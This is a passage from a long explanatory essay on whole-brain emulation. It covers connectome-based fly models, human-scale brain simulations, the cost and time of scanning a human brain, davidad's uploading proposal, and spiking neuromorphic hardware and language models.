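A map published in September 2026 fills one of the gaps in Eon's model. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* describes a male fly connectome with over 166,000 neurons and some 125 million connections. Unlike the female map that Shiu used, it includes the ventral nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. Modellers can now send commands through the fly's own motor circuits instead of relying on ready-made controllers.

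A simulation of 4,604 neurons that control a fly's front legs, taken from an earlier map of a male nerve cord, gives some reason to expect this to work for walking. Steady stimulation of certain descending neurons produced rhythmic activity in the leg circuits, and experiments on live flies supported the predictions. The researchers then removed neurons from the model until only three remained, and those three could still produce the rhythm.

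Comparing the new map of the male fly brain with the female brain shows that a model of one fly's brain can't represent every other fly's. Berg, Beckett and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome*. According to MRC LMB's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*, 12% of neurons in the male brain have sex-related wiring differences, compared with 4% in the female.

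Within days of the release, hobbyists had connected the map to video games. Gizmodo's *Google Mapped a Fruit Fly’s Brain* describes a Doom project in which each image from the game stimulates sensory neurons, and the resulting activity operates the controls. When the player takes damage, the program also stimulates two dopamine neurons as a training signal. The network can learn from this signal only if the program also has a rule for changing the network's synapses.

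Mineault examined the demonstrations whose code he could find and concluded that most don't complete the loop from sensation to movement. One that plays the rhythm game Beat Saber has learned only one track and makes little use of visual input. Other projects train a flexible program on top of the connectome or adjust the connectome itself, so the original wiring may contribute little. He says that getting a full loop to work in an intact connectome remains a research problem.

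### How to test an emulation

An emulation has to do the same things as the brain for the same reasons. Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* therefore argues that researchers should score how closely an emulation's internal activity matches the animal's, not how well it performs a task. A virtual fly that finds food faster than the original may be a worse emulation, even if it would make a better robot. The foundation suggests checking the emulation for patterns known from the real brain, such as the ring of neurons that acts as a fly's compass.

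Researchers can fit a model to some recordings and test whether it predicts the rest. A purely statistical model may pass this test, so they also need to make the same change to the animal and the model, such as silencing the same neurons, and compare the results. A model that fits the recordings without capturing how the brain produced them is more likely to fail this second test. Tests in a virtual body can add evidence about behaviour, provided that the model does better than both a shuffled connectome and a simple script.

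Zanichelli and colleagues say that the field has no standard set of such tests. Carboncopies is developing a Brain Emulation Challenge to compare methods, and Eon is drafting a framework for describing how faithful an emulation is. An upload would need further tests of whether it has the original's memories and character. These would be especially difficult because current methods of mapping synapses destroy the brain, so researchers would have to make any recordings for comparison before the scan. Few people would let researchers switch off parts of their brain to collect them.

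### Models with billions of neurons

The largest simulations have far more neurons than the fly models, but much less reliable wiring:

| Brain or network | Computer | Neurons | Synapses | Neuron model | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patches of macaque visual cortex | 32 GPUs | 4.1 million | 24 billion | Single point | About 1/15 of real time |
| Mouse cortex | Fugaku | About 9 million | 26 billion | Hundreds of compartments | 1/32 of real time |
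| Random test network | LEONARDO, 12,000 GPUs | 3.4 billion | 38 trillion | Single point | – |
| Human brain, Fudan University | 14,012 GPUs | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | Single point | 1/65 to 1/119 of real time |
| Human brain, normal and epileptic | LineShine, 18,432 nodes | 86 billion | About 100 trillion | Spiking | – |

*Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (Lu, Du and colleagues, 2022) describes the Fudan model, which is based on MRI scans of a member of the research team. The team divided the brain into about 24,000 blocks and gave each one neurons in proportion to its grey matter. They roughly estimated how strongly the blocks connect using diffusion MRI, which detects how water moves along nerve fibres but can't show individual synapses or the direction in which signals travel. The program therefore drew the connections between neurons at random, within limits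 set by the scans and general anatomy, and no connection in the model corresponds to a known synapse in the person's brain.

The average neuron in the Fudan simulation has about 560 synapses, compared with some 2,000 in a real brain. Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues (2025) say in *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* that the Fudan software doesn't store information for individual synapses. There is a good reason not to, since the 14,012 GPUs have 16 gigabytes of memory each, which comes to less than 5 bytes per synapse even if the neurons take up no space. An upload could not save memory this way, or the way Izhikevich's 2005 simulation did.

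Lu and colleagues adjusted the strengths of the connections until the model's simulated brain scan resembled the real one. At rest, the correlation between the two reached 0.93. This shows that the fitting worked, but it is weak evidence that the model is right, because they had tuned it to the same signal. They did the fitting on a network of only 200 million neurons, with 100 connections each, and found that much larger networks, up to 86 billion neurons, gave very similar scans. Matching the scan therefore can't confirm the details of a network of either size.

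They then tested the model on a task in which the same person rated how pleasant 30 pictures were. They fed it a signal reconstructed from activity in the person's visual cortex during the task and compared the rest of the model's brain activity with the real scan. The average correlation was 0.53, falling to 0.35 in the brainstem. Ratings predicted from the model's activity correlated at 0.575 with the person's actual ratings. This is a harder test, but because the input came from the person's brain, it may already have contained some information about the ratings.

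A more recent human-scale model, *CerebroSim* (2026), has about twice as many synapses as the Fudan model, but also gets its large-scale wiring from diffusion MRI. More powerful computers allowed a fuller network, but data are still scarce. The model's epileptic version is less stable than the version with normal resting activity.

The mouse cortex model on Japan's Fugaku supercomputer has much more realistic neurons, following electrical signals through hundreds of compartments in each one. Its builders used pooled data on cell types and on connections between regions, as the Allen Institute's *One of world’s most detailed virtual brain simulations* explains, so it is also a generic model. Anton Arkhipov, who worked on it, told GeekWire that a macaque's whole brain, with 6 billion neurons, could fit on the same machine. If the computation grew in proportion to the number of neurons, simulating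 one second of the macaque's brain activity would take about six hours.

A human cortex has roughly 1,800 times as many neurons as the mouse model. Simulating it in real time at the same efficiency would take about 57,000 Fugakus, with a combined peak speed of 2.5×10^22 FLOP/s. That is close to the 10^22 that Sandberg and Bostrom estimated for detailed neurons, although programs rarely reach a computer's peak speed. The later estimate of 1.4×10^19 FLOP/s assumes five compartments per neuron, so it is probably far too low if an emulation needs hundreds.

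Arkhipov also told GeekWire that a model can run well without being complete or accurate. The mouse model lacks neuromodulators and detailed sensory input, and he said both need much more data.

European researchers hope to simulate a human cortex on JUPITER, a German supercomputer. Golosio and colleagues tested their method with random networks on up to 1,024 GPUs of Italy's LEONARDO, and projected that JUPITER could hold 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses. *Towards brain scale simulations using NEST GPU* (2025) describes the larger run in the table, which used all of LEONARDO. These networks show that the software can handle large numbers of connections, but they don't show that the connections resemble those in anyone's brain.

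Futurism reports that a team led by Markus Diesmann plans the human-scale run. No result seems to be public yet. The brain project in NVIDIA's *At ISC, JUPITER Shows What Exascale Science Looks Like* is CytoNet, an AI model that is trained on images of brain tissue and doesn't simulate spiking neurons.

Even with a fast enough computer, researchers would still have to fit the model to a person. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* calls large spiking models poorly suited to this, because fitting requires running them repeatedly with different settings. At the Fudan model's slowest speed, each run takes two hours to simulate one minute of brain activity.

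### Why fixed synapses matter

The fly models, the mouse cortex model and both human-scale models lack long-term plasticity. A person emulated without it might remember life before the scan and follow a conversation while the relevant neurons stayed active, but would keep no trace of the conversation once that activity faded. This would be worse than most human amnesia, since people who can't form new memories of events can often still learn skills.

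Adding plasticity to a brain model requires data that a connectome doesn't contain, because a connectome comes from dead tissue and captures a single moment. It may show that a synapse is large, but not how much the synapse would have grown after another hour of use. To measure that, experimenters must control the spikes on both sides of a living synapse, measure its strength before and after, and repeat with different timings. The result may also depend on cell type, the activity of neighbouring synapses, and chemicals such as dopamine.

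Researchers can do such experiments on small numbers of cells, but a human brain has many types of neurons and over a hundred trillion synapses. Recordings of normal activity are a poor substitute, because several different sets of parameters can often explain the same recording. Zanichelli and colleagues add that neuromodulators are even harder to track than spikes, and that very few datasets combine the structure and activity of the same animal. *CerebroSim* leaves out plasticity because the biological evidence isn't good enough to set its parameters across a whole brain.

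Nobody has emulated a person, so we can only infer what a slightly wrong rule would do. The main danger is that small errors could accumulate. Suppose each spike strengthened a synapse by one part in a million too much. At one spike per second, the synapse would be 9% too strong after a day and about 13 times its correct strength after a month. Real brains have processes that pull synapses back towards a normal range, and a good emulation would include them. But researchers would have to measure those processes too, and an error in those measurements could make the whole network settle at the wrong level of activity.

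If synapses changed too easily, new experiences might overwrite old memories, or activity might build up into something like a seizure. If they changed too little, the emulated person would forget or struggle to learn. An incorrect response to dopamine could gradually change what the person wanted or feared. So an emulation that passed every test on its first day might still become a different person over the following year.

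Small errors might not always do so much damage. Healthy people's brains differ, and they keep working through ageing, illness and drugs that affect synapses. An emulation whose errors stayed within that range might differ only slightly in temperament. Nobody knows how much error a brain model could tolerate, and finding out would take a long time on present computers. At the Fudan model's slowest speed, one day of experience would take about four months to simulate.

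### How far wiring alone can go

Optimists can reply that wiring has predicted more than many neuroscientists expected. Shiu and colleagues left out most of what biologists know about neurons, yet still identified circuits for feeding and grooming with their model. Preserving Hope, though critical of Eon, calls this a striking demonstration. In The Transmitter's *Connectomics 2.0*, the neuroscientist Sebastian Seung describes such work as the beginning of an entirely new field. If a few measurements for each cell type are enough to fill in what a connectome leaves out, emulators won't need to record every neuron. They also might not need to measure plasticity at every synapse, if a few rules cover most of them.

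This argument weakens the claim that an emulation must reproduce every ion channel. But feeding and grooming are largely innate. Mineault notes that flies have very similar brains and that their wiring determines much of what they do, whereas learning shapes much of the function of a mammal's cortex. An upload would have to preserve what was learned, and the fly experiments barely test that. Predicting that sugar makes a fly feed is also much easier than predicting what a particular fly will do after a particular experience.

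More biological detail won't necessarily close the gap. One reviewer of *The digital sphinx* points to the failure of the Blue Brain Project, an earlier attempt to build detailed brain models, and warns that scientists often don't know which details to measure. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore recommend starting with worms, zebrafish and flies, and combining wiring, activity and molecular data from the same individuals. Researchers could then remove details from a working model to learn which ones matter. For now, only models of very small nervous systems have trustworthy wiring. Models with 86 billion neurons take their wiring from scans too coarse to show individual cells.

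## Scanning a human brain: methods, cost and time

A faster chip can run an upload more cheaply, but it can't show how the person's brain is wired. That information is in about 1,200 cubic centimetres of tissue, in structures as small as a few tens of nanometres (millionths of a millimetre). Someone has to preserve, prepare and image all of that tissue. Better computers help trace the neurons afterwards, but they don't help with the chemistry or the microscopes. This is one reason Schons doubts that AI will speed up brain emulation as much as it speeds up purely digital work.

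### From tissue to wiring diagram

Scanning at this level of detail destroys the brain. At death, technicians pump chemicals through it to fix its structure in place, then take it out and cut it into pieces small enough for the equipment. Pieces a millimetre thick work well, but Zanichelli and colleagues warn that larger brains are harder to cut smoothly.

For electron microscopy, a machine usually shaves each piece into sections 30 to 100 nanometres thick. For expansion microscopy, technicians soak the tissue in a gel that swells in water and pulls the molecules apart evenly, so that a light microscope can resolve details that were previously too small. Both methods produce an enormous stack of images. Software aligns the images, traces each neuron from image to image and finds the synapses. People then correct the software's mistakes, a step called proofreading.

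Tracing axons through the images has to be almost perfect. The thinnest axons are about 50 nanometres wide, and one millimetre of axon runs through 50,000 images if they are 20 nanometres apart. If the software had a one in 100,000 chance of losing the axon at each image, it would fail to follow that millimetre to the end about 39% of the time, and some axons are a thousand times longer. A "split" error breaks one neuron into pieces, and a "merge" error joins two neurons into one, which gives both of them false connections.

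### Electron microscopy and expansion microscopy

Electron microscopes easily resolve synapses, but their greyscale images contain little chemical information. Two synapses can look the same but have different receptors, the proteins that detect the neurotransmitter and help determine how strongly the next cell responds. This is one reason builders of connectome-based models have had to guess so many settings.

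Light microscopes can't distinguish details less than about 250 nanometres apart. Researchers using LICONN, a method published in 2025, expanded mouse brain tissue about 16-fold in each direction, which improved the effective resolution to 20 nanometres sideways and 50 in depth. They traced neurons about as accurately as the best electron microscopy projects do. They also labelled certain proteins with fluorescent markers, so the same images showed which synapses excite neurons and which inhibit them. Another team has labelled more than 20 proteins in one specimen by staining it repeatedly.

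LICONN is slow, at about 17 million voxels (three-dimensional pixels) per second. A top electron microscope, which scans with 91 beams at once, can average up to 200 million. However, LICONN's speed comes from the standard microscope its developers used, not from the expansion. ExA-SPIM, a light microscope designed for large expanded samples, records 946 million voxels per second, though not yet in fine enough detail to trace every neuron. If someone combined its speed with LICONN's detail, expansion microscopy would be much the faster method. The table gives the number of microscope-years each option would take, where one microscope-year is one microscope running nonstop for a year:

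| | Electron microscopy, 91 beams | LICONN as demonstrated | LICONN's detail at ExA-SPIM's speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In use | In use on tiny samples | Not yet built |
| Voxels per second | 200 million | 17 million | 946 million |
| Mouse brain | 80 microscope-years | 370 microscope-years | 7 microscope-years |
| Human brain | 190,000 microscope-years | 900,000 microscope-years | 16,000 microscope-years |

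### Barcodes and PATHFINDER

Proofreading has been the most expensive step, at over 95% of the cost of some projects. Checking the local branches of one pyramidal cell, a common type of neuron in the mouse cortex, takes about 40 hours. In a cubic millimetre of human cortex described in a 2024 paper, software found about 16,000 cells, but the first release included only 104 that people had proofread.

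PATHFINDER, an AI system from Google Research, automates much of this work. It first generates many ways of joining fragments into neurons. A separate network, trained on thousands of human-checked neurons, then uses a larger area to estimate whether each proposed shape is plausible. For example, a real axon doesn't usually turn into a dendrite halfway along. On high-quality electron microscope images, PATHFINDER let people proofread 84 times as much tissue per hour. Zanichelli and colleagues caution that researchers still need to show similar gains on other kinds of data.

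Protein barcodes make neurons easier to tell apart. In PRISM, a method from the nonprofit E11 Bio, viruses deliver genes for 18 marker proteins, and each neuron makes a random combination of them. Researchers expand the tissue, stain for a few markers at a time and read off each neuron's combination. If an axon disappears at a damaged section, software can use its barcode to find it on the other side, even across gaps of hundreds of micrometres. In about a hundredth of a cubic millimetre of mouse hippocampus, barcodes made automatic tracing eight times as accurate.

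If each marker is simply present or absent, 18 of them give about 262,000 combinations, so many neurons in a large brain would share a combination. That matters little if those neurons are far apart. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that with 25 markers, only about 10 million neurons in a human brain would have a synapse with a neuron that has the same barcode. Delivery is a bigger problem, since the best virus they mention for injection into the blood reaches only 5 to 20% of brain cells. Neurons also have to be alive to make the marker proteins, so a person who wanted a barcoded scan would need gene therapy throughout the brain before dying, and the method couldn't help with brains that are already preserved.

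### What a mouse brain would cost

The first worm connectome cost about $16,500 per neuron. Recent projects on zebrafish larvae and fruit flies cost about $100 per neuron, but mammals are harder, and Schons puts proofreading alone at about $1,000 per neuron for rodents. Mapping a whole brain for $1 billion would require a total cost of roughly $10 per neuron for a mouse and one cent for a human. The human figure is 10,000 times lower than the recent cost for small animals. It is even further below the rodent estimate, but that estimate is probably too high for the average human neuron, because estimates for mammals are often based on the most difficult cells. Four fifths of human neurons are in the cerebellum, and most of those are small and simple.

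According to Schons, a 2023 Wellcome Trust study estimated that imaging a whole mouse brain would cost $200 to $300 million, with 20 electron microscopes running for about five years, and that proofreading the map would cost another $7 to $21 billion. The whole project could take 17 years. Zanichelli and colleagues cite the same study for a proofreading cost of "upwards of $1 billion". In 2026, Schons estimated that expansion microscopy, barcodes and PATHFINDER would reduce the total to about five years and $100 million.

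PATHFINDER can't account for the whole reduction. Dividing the Wellcome Trust's proofreading costs by 84 gives $83 to $250 million, which could use up Schons's entire $100 million budget. That budget is also lower than the earlier estimate for imaging alone, so it is realistic only if expansion microscopy makes imaging much cheaper and proofreading becomes almost fully automatic. Elsewhere in the essay, Schons says a first mouse map would cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars and later ones tens of millions, which is easier to defend.

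Nobody has mapped the wiring of a whole mouse brain yet. The largest published map comes from MICrONS, a project that imaged one cubic millimetre, mostly of visual cortex. The map contains more than half a billion connections (Princeton University, 2025) and took over 150 scientists more than seven years (NIH's *Scientists map unprecedented detail of connections and visual perception in the mouse*). By January 2025, people had proofread the axons of only about 1,700 of its roughly 120,000 neurons.

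The next projects are ten times larger. Allen Institute's *Projects launch to map brain connections in mouse and macaque* describes one team's plan to map 10 cubic millimetres of mouse brain in five years with two 91-beam electron microscopes. At that pace, mapping a whole mouse brain in the same time would take nearly 100 microscopes, although the team is still developing its methods. A Harvard-led group planned to map 10 cubic millimetres of hippocampus, but The Transmitter's *Multisite connectome teams lose federal funding as result of Harvard cuts* reports that such projects lost their grants in 2025. Harvard promised $250 million of its own for all the affected research, and technical work on the hippocampus project seems to be continuing.

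Davi Bock, whose lab took 21 million images for the fruit fly connectome, is also leading a $19 million effort to make the equipment more widely available (The Transmitter, *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology*, 2026). But a human brain has about 2,400 times the volume of a mouse's. Forrest Collman, a MICrONS scientist, told The New York Times (2025) that mapping a human brain "feels like outside the range of what is possible" for now.

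### Sixteen thousand microscopes for a year

The speeds that Zanichelli and colleagues report make it possible to work out how large a human scan would be. LICONN imaged about 0.001 cubic millimetres in 6.5 hours, so one microscope running all year would cover about 1.35 cubic millimetres:

- a human brain at LICONN's speed: 1,200,000 mm³ ÷ 1.35 mm³ per year ≈ 900,000 microscope-years
- ExA-SPIM's speed advantage: 946 ÷ 17 ≈ 56
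- a human brain at ExA-SPIM's speed: 900,000 ÷ 56 ≈ 16,000 microscope-years

A human brain could be scanned in one year with 16,000 ExA-SPIM microscopes, or in ten years with 1,600. At $175,000 to $250,000 each, the microscopes for a one-year scan would cost $2.8 to $4 billion. Electron microscopes would cost far more. Even a five-year scan would need 38,000 of them at $0.5 to $10 million each, or $19 to $380 billion before maintenance.

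The estimate of 16,000 microscope-years assumes an instrument that nobody has built. ExA-SPIM's optics resolve about 1,000 nanometres, so tissue would have to expand 50-fold to match LICONN's resolution of 20 nanometres. Researchers have expanded tissue 40-fold or more, but not whole brains, and better lenses are in development. Each extra round of staining for more proteins also requires imaging the tissue again, so five rounds would take 80,000 microscope-years.

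Schons estimates that a first human connectome would cost about $100 billion, some 25 times the cost of these microscopes. He multiplied his mouse estimate by 1,000, using current prices for equipment and storage. This assumes that a project a thousand times larger would be no cheaper per neuron, though mass production would surely lower the price of microscopes. The $4 billion, however, covers only the microscopes. Technicians would also have to prepare 1.2 million blocks of a cubic millimetre each, or one every 26 seconds for a year. The raw images would fill more than 2 zettabytes (2×10^21 bytes), compared with about 16 zettabytes of digital storage worldwide in 2025. Compression has reduced electron microscope images 128-fold without harming the tracing, which would make storage manageable if it worked equally well on coloured images of expanded tissue.

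Both figures also assume that proofreading becomes nearly free. PATHFINDER allows proofreading of about 67,200 cubic micrometres per hour. If that means an hour of human work, the earlier rate was 800 cubic micrometres per hour, and proofreading a mouse brain would have cost about $6 billion at $10 per hour. This is close to the low end of the Wellcome Trust's estimate, so the interpretation is probably right. A human brain at the new rate would still take 18 billion hours, or $180 billion, which is more than Schons's entire budget. The total therefore depends more on how much checking AI leaves for people than on the price of microscopes. Schons says many experts expect to solve proofreading soon, and he may be right, but it has to improve by another factor of about a hundred before a scan could cost only a few billion dollars.

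Elsewhere in the essay, Schons is more optimistic and budgets tens of billions of dollars for the first human emulation, including the scan. He says his margins of error are high, at ten times the cost or more. The evidence doesn't support a range much narrower than roughly $5 to $200 billion.

### Davidad's uploading proposal

David Dalrymple, an AI safety researcher known as davidad, has proposed a way to produce human uploads before 2040, given unlimited funding. He hoped that uploaded researchers could run faster than living ones and solve AI safety problems in time. He discussed the plan with Sandberg, the neurotechnology researcher Lisa Thiergart and the discussion's organiser, jacobjacob, in *Does davidad’s uploading moonshot work?* (2023).

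He estimates the cost for a brain of 1,400 cubic centimetres, expanded 11-fold in each direction to 1.9 cubic metres. He assumes that a light microscope images 10,000 cubic micrometres of expanded tissue per second, so the whole brain takes 6 million microscope-years. Finishing in ten years would require 600,000 microscopes at $200,000 each, or $120 billion. LICONN has since imaged tissue about six times as fast, measured by the volume of original tissue, so this part of the plan looks easier now than it did in 2023.

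Davidad also considered using synchrotrons, large particle accelerators that produce X-rays able to penetrate deep into tissue. He estimated that 300 beamlines at $10 million each could scan the expanded brain in ten years, for $3 billion. This assumes that the time to scan a cubic millimetre falls from ten minutes to one. SYNAPSE, an Asia-Pacific collaboration, has already reached one minute, but on unexpanded tissue, and it has no plans to resolve synapses.

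X-rays can distinguish very few molecular labels. Davidad argued that thought is too fast to depend on chemicals diffusing over long distances, so the scan can concentrate on synapses and cell membranes. But it must also show the density of each kind of membrane protein, because these determine how a neuron responds, and he guessed that there are at least dozens of kinds. He estimated a 70% or so chance that this would be a serious obstacle. If the shape of a synapse turned out to predict its receptors, the cheap X-ray scan would be enough. To find out, researchers would first have to measure both in samples from every part of the brain.

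Another participant worried more about the research process, because when a simulation disagrees with the living tissue, the fault may lie in the simulation, the scan, the original recording or something nobody thought to measure. A team could spend years adjusting parameters to hide the problem. In reply, Davidad suggested practising on organoids, tiny clumps of human neurons grown in a lab, which researchers can record alive and then scan. However, organoids have no behaviour to test an emulation against. One commenter preferred to finish emulating the worm first, since some of its learning takes place inside neurons rather than at their synapses.

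The commenters also objected that the speed argument applies only to quick reactions, while research takes weeks of learning. Davidad agreed that uploads made by any process he knew of probably couldn't learn or form memories. He said he was no longer pursuing uploading, partly because he didn't think it would solve the safety problem even if it worked.

### After the first scan

Later scans would be cheaper because the microscopes would already exist. Schons expects each human connectome after the first to cost tens of billions of dollars, which covers preparing the tissue, storing the images and processing them. Even if the price fell much further, the number of microscopes would limit how many people could be scanned. The 16,000 microscopes in the example above could scan one person a year, so scanning a thousand people a year would take 16 million.

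A generic brain model avoids most of this. Because it draws on many donors, its builders can replace a damaged block with tissue from someone else, or repeat a scan if they find they missed an important protein. An upload has to come from one person's brain, so losing a block may mean losing a memory, and the builders can't use another brain to replace the block or redo the scan. Schons therefore expects the first human emulations to be generic, and considers transferring a person's identity far more speculative.

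Once either kind of model exists, its owners can copy it without another scan. The cost of scanning therefore limits how many different people could become uploads, but not how many digital minds there could be. A large population could consist of copies of one generic model or of a few people. Each additional person would have to agree to a procedure that destroys their brain. In the discussion of davidad's plan, one commenter expected that only very unusual people would volunteer, while another said he probably would if he were about to die of cancer anyway.

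## Neuromorphic AI that copies no one

Building neuromorphic AI doesn't require scanning a volunteer's brain or mapping anyone's synapses. Developers could ignore details that matter only for reproducing a particular person, and they could test most ideas on a computer without waiting years for a connectome. Whether this route produces human-level AI before other approaches depends on whether brain-like principles work better than the methods companies already use.

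### What engineers hope to borrow

Engineers can't tell from the brain's 20-watt power use which of its features make it so efficient. Kudithipudi and colleagues think engineers would achieve such efficiency faster by starting from solutions evolution has already found than by designing from scratch.

Much of the hope for neuromorphic hardware comes from how its energy use grows with size. According to Katti and colleagues, the energy a conventional computer uses to move data grows roughly with the cube of the system's size. Spreading small memories among the processors reduces this growth to the square, and stacking memory in layers above them could reduce it to the power of 1.5. If a system grew tenfold, its energy use would rise 1,000-fold, 100-fold or 32-fold respectively. The 32-fold figure requires sparse activity, because a stack of busy circuits would overheat.

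Some designs go further and let the memory do the arithmetic. Suppose a grid of wires has an adjustable resistor at every crossing. An input voltage V_j on each row drives a current through each resistor in proportion to its conductance G_ij, and the currents add up in the columns:

I_i = Σ_j G_ij·V_j

This is the multiplication of a matrix by a vector, which makes up most of the computation in a neural network. For N inputs and N outputs, a digital chip needs N² multiplications, whereas the grid does them all at once. Rager and Webster, in an essay on the safety of neuromorphic hardware, say this could improve speed and energy efficiency about a hundredfold. But the grid doesn't need spikes, so conventional AI, which consists largely of such multiplications, would benefit too.

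The brain also keeps learning while it works. Most AI models learn in a separate training phase, after which their connection strengths stay fixed. Training them further on new material tends to overwrite what they learned before, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. A system that could learn from each day's experience without forgetting would have an ability that conventional models still largely lack. But continual learning uses a lot of the brain's energy. Of the 3 watts that Katti and colleagues assign to the cortex's grey matter, about 1.3 go to changing synapses, some 26 times as much as to computation. A machine that copied this ability might therefore save less energy than expected.

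Investors have begun to fund this approach. SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (2026) describes a company that wants to build brain-inspired models that use much less power than large language models. Flourish says that a server-grade graphics card uses about 30 times as much energy as a brain to process information. That is roughly the ratio of one such card's power draw to the brain's 20 watts, so it is weak evidence of how much useful work either does per joule.

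### How to train a network that spikes

Conventional networks learn by backpropagation. A program calculates how a slight change in each connection strength would affect the final error, then adjusts every strength to reduce that error. This requires each unit's output to vary smoothly with its input.

A spiking neuron's output is 1 if its voltage u reaches the threshold θ, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the threshold is 1 and the voltage is 0.90. Strengthening a connection might raise the voltage to 0.91, but the neuron still wouldn't fire, so the error wouldn't change. The slope that backpropagation needs is zero everywhere except at the threshold, where it is infinite. A zero slope doesn't show that a somewhat larger change would have made the neuron fire.

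The usual remedy is a surrogate gradient. The network still produces all-or-nothing spikes when it runs, but during the backward calculation the program pretends that the output changed smoothly near the threshold. A common choice for the pretended slope is

h(u) = 1 / (1 + k·|u − θ|)²

where k sets how quickly the slope falls off. With k = 10 and a threshold of 1, a neuron at 0.90 gets a slope of 0.25, while one at 0.10 gets only 0.01. For a single time step, the change to a connection is then

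Δw = −η · e · h(u) · s

Here s is 1 if a spike arrived through the connection and 0 if not, e is the effect of the neuron's output on the final error, and η sets the step size. Training therefore mostly adjusts neurons that nearly fired or barely fired.

The method works, but because a neuron's voltage carries over from one moment to the next, the program must trace errors back through time as well as through layers. It has to store the network's state at every step, so a network that takes ten steps over an input needs about ten times as much memory for those states. The slopes are also fictitious, and the inaccuracies they cause can build up in a deep network. Wunderlich and Pehle showed in 2021 that a program can compute exact gradients by tracking how the timing of each spike would shift, but this is more complicated to apply to large models.

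Training with surrogate gradients usually takes place on GPUs because it requires dense arithmetic and sends errors back through the whole network. Katti and colleagues say that most neuromorphic chips still run networks trained elsewhere, although Loihi and SpiNNaker support some on-chip learning. The local learning rules commonly used on these chips avoid the backward calculation, but they adjust each synapse using only information about the two neurons it connects, which isn't enough to determine how the change will affect the network's final output.

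Developers can also convert a trained conventional network into a spiking one. If they represent each number as a count of spikes, T time steps can distinguish only T + 1 values. Matching the 256 levels of an 8-bit number takes 255 steps and up to 255 spikes, which could easily use more energy than the multiplication they replace. Practical conversions therefore use coarser numbers, fewer steps or messages that each carry a whole number. These choices save energy but make the network less like a brain.

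### Spiking language models

Language models allow a direct comparison between neuromorphic and mainstream AI. Zhu and colleagues (2023) trained SpikeGPT with surrogate gradients. SpikingBrain, a 2025 project led by researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, instead converted an existing model. Also in 2025, Abreu and colleagues adapted a small language model to Loihi 2 in *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2*.

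| Model | Parameters | Ran on | Accuracy | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpikeGPT | 216 million | GPUs | Competitive with non-spiking models on the tests its developers chose | An estimated 20 times fewer operations on suitable neuromorphic hardware |
| SpikingBrain-7B | 7 billion | GPUs | About 66% on MMLU, an exam covering many subjects, against 74% for the conventional model it came from | 69% of the values in its spiking code are zero |
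| MatMul-free model | 370 million | Loihi 2 | No loss when its developers reduced its numerical precision to suit the chip | Half the energy and up to three times the speed of conventional language models on a small GPU |

Only the Loihi 2 result comes from a neuromorphic chip, and Abreu and colleagues call it preliminary. The model used is also the least brain-like of the three. Its connection strengths take only the values −1, 0 and 1, which turns multiplication into addition and subtraction, and its units can send each other whole numbers instead of plain spikes. The twofold energy saving is useful for a phone or a robot, but it is far smaller than the 2,200-fold saving in the worm experiment described earlier, where the competing software was badly suited to such a tiny network.

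SpikingBrain shows how much spiking models still depend on conventional ones. Its developers started from Qwen2.5-7B, which had already been trained on about 18 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), and trained it on about 150 billion more, so more than 99% of the training data went into a conventional network. Its sparsity is also modest compared with that of real neurons, which are silent far more of the time. If 69% of the values are zero, a chip that skipped all of them would do at most about 3.2 times less work. The model is more than 100 times as fast as its conventional counterpart at starting to answer a prompt of 4 million tokens, but that gain comes mainly from replacing the standard attention mechanism, whose computation grows with the square of the text's length, and non-spiking models can make the same replacement.

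Eugene Izhikevich, whose simulation with 10^15 synapses was discussed earlier, gives a much bolder figure. Katti and colleagues cite his 2025 work for a way to reproduce transformers, the design behind most language models, that uses spikes and look-up tables and needs 10,000 times fewer computational resources. They don't mention any trained model that achieves this at a useful level of accuracy. Such a model would change the outlook for neuromorphic AI more than any existing chip has.

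These models are very far from the frontier. GPT-4, released in 2023, has over a trillion parameters according to Katti and colleagues, about 140 times as many as SpikingBrain-7B and 2,700 times as many as the model on Loihi 2. It scored 86% on MMLU, 20 percentage points above SpikingBrain-7B, and conventional models have improved enormously since then. A larger SpikingBrain has 76 billion parameters, but it too runs on GPUs and started from a conventional model. These projects show that models using spikes can produce fluent language, but there is no sign yet that spikes make a model more intelligent.

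### Tests of continual learning

Neuromorphic hardware looks better at learning while in use, though on much simpler tasks. In *Real-time Continual Learning on Intel Loihi 2* (2025), Hajizada and colleagues trained a chip to recognise household objects from a few examples at a time. The network stores prototypes, or typical examples, of each kind of object. It assigns new neurons to unfamiliar objects, and it makes well-established prototypes harder to change so that new objects don't overwrite old ones.

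Its accuracy was competitive with methods that avoid forgetting by storing old examples and retraining on them. Each update took 0.33 milliseconds and 0.05 millijoules on Loihi 2, compared with 23.2 milliseconds and 281 millijoules for the best alternative on a small GPU, making the chip 70 times as fast and 5,600 times as energy-efficient. These figures imply a power draw of about 0.15 watts for Loihi 2 and 12 watts for the GPU, so speed and low power contributed about equally to the energy saving. A nearly idle Loihi 2 drew half a watt in the worm experiment, which suggests that the comparison leaves out some of the chip's idle power.

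Even with that power included, the advantage would probably remain above a thousandfold. This is the best kind of evidence for neuromorphic AI, because the chip does something that conventional hardware does awkwardly. But learning to recognise another type of cup is far simpler than mastering a profession. A human-level system would have to connect new facts to old ones, correct mistaken beliefs and decide what is worth remembering, and a list of prototypes can't do that. Conventional models can also address the problem without copying the brain's method, by keeping notes or searching records of earlier work, and their developers can retrain them.

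### How much AI owes to neuroscience

Early AI research borrowed heavily from the study of brains and animals. Artificial neural networks began in the 1940s as simplified models of neurons. In the 1950s and 1960s, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found cells in the visual cortex of cats that respond to edges in one small part of the scene, and others that respond to an edge anywhere within a wider area. In 1980, Kunihiko Fukushima built an artificial network with two matching kinds of unit. It was a forerunner of convolutional networks such as AlexNet. Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from reward, drew on experiments with animals.

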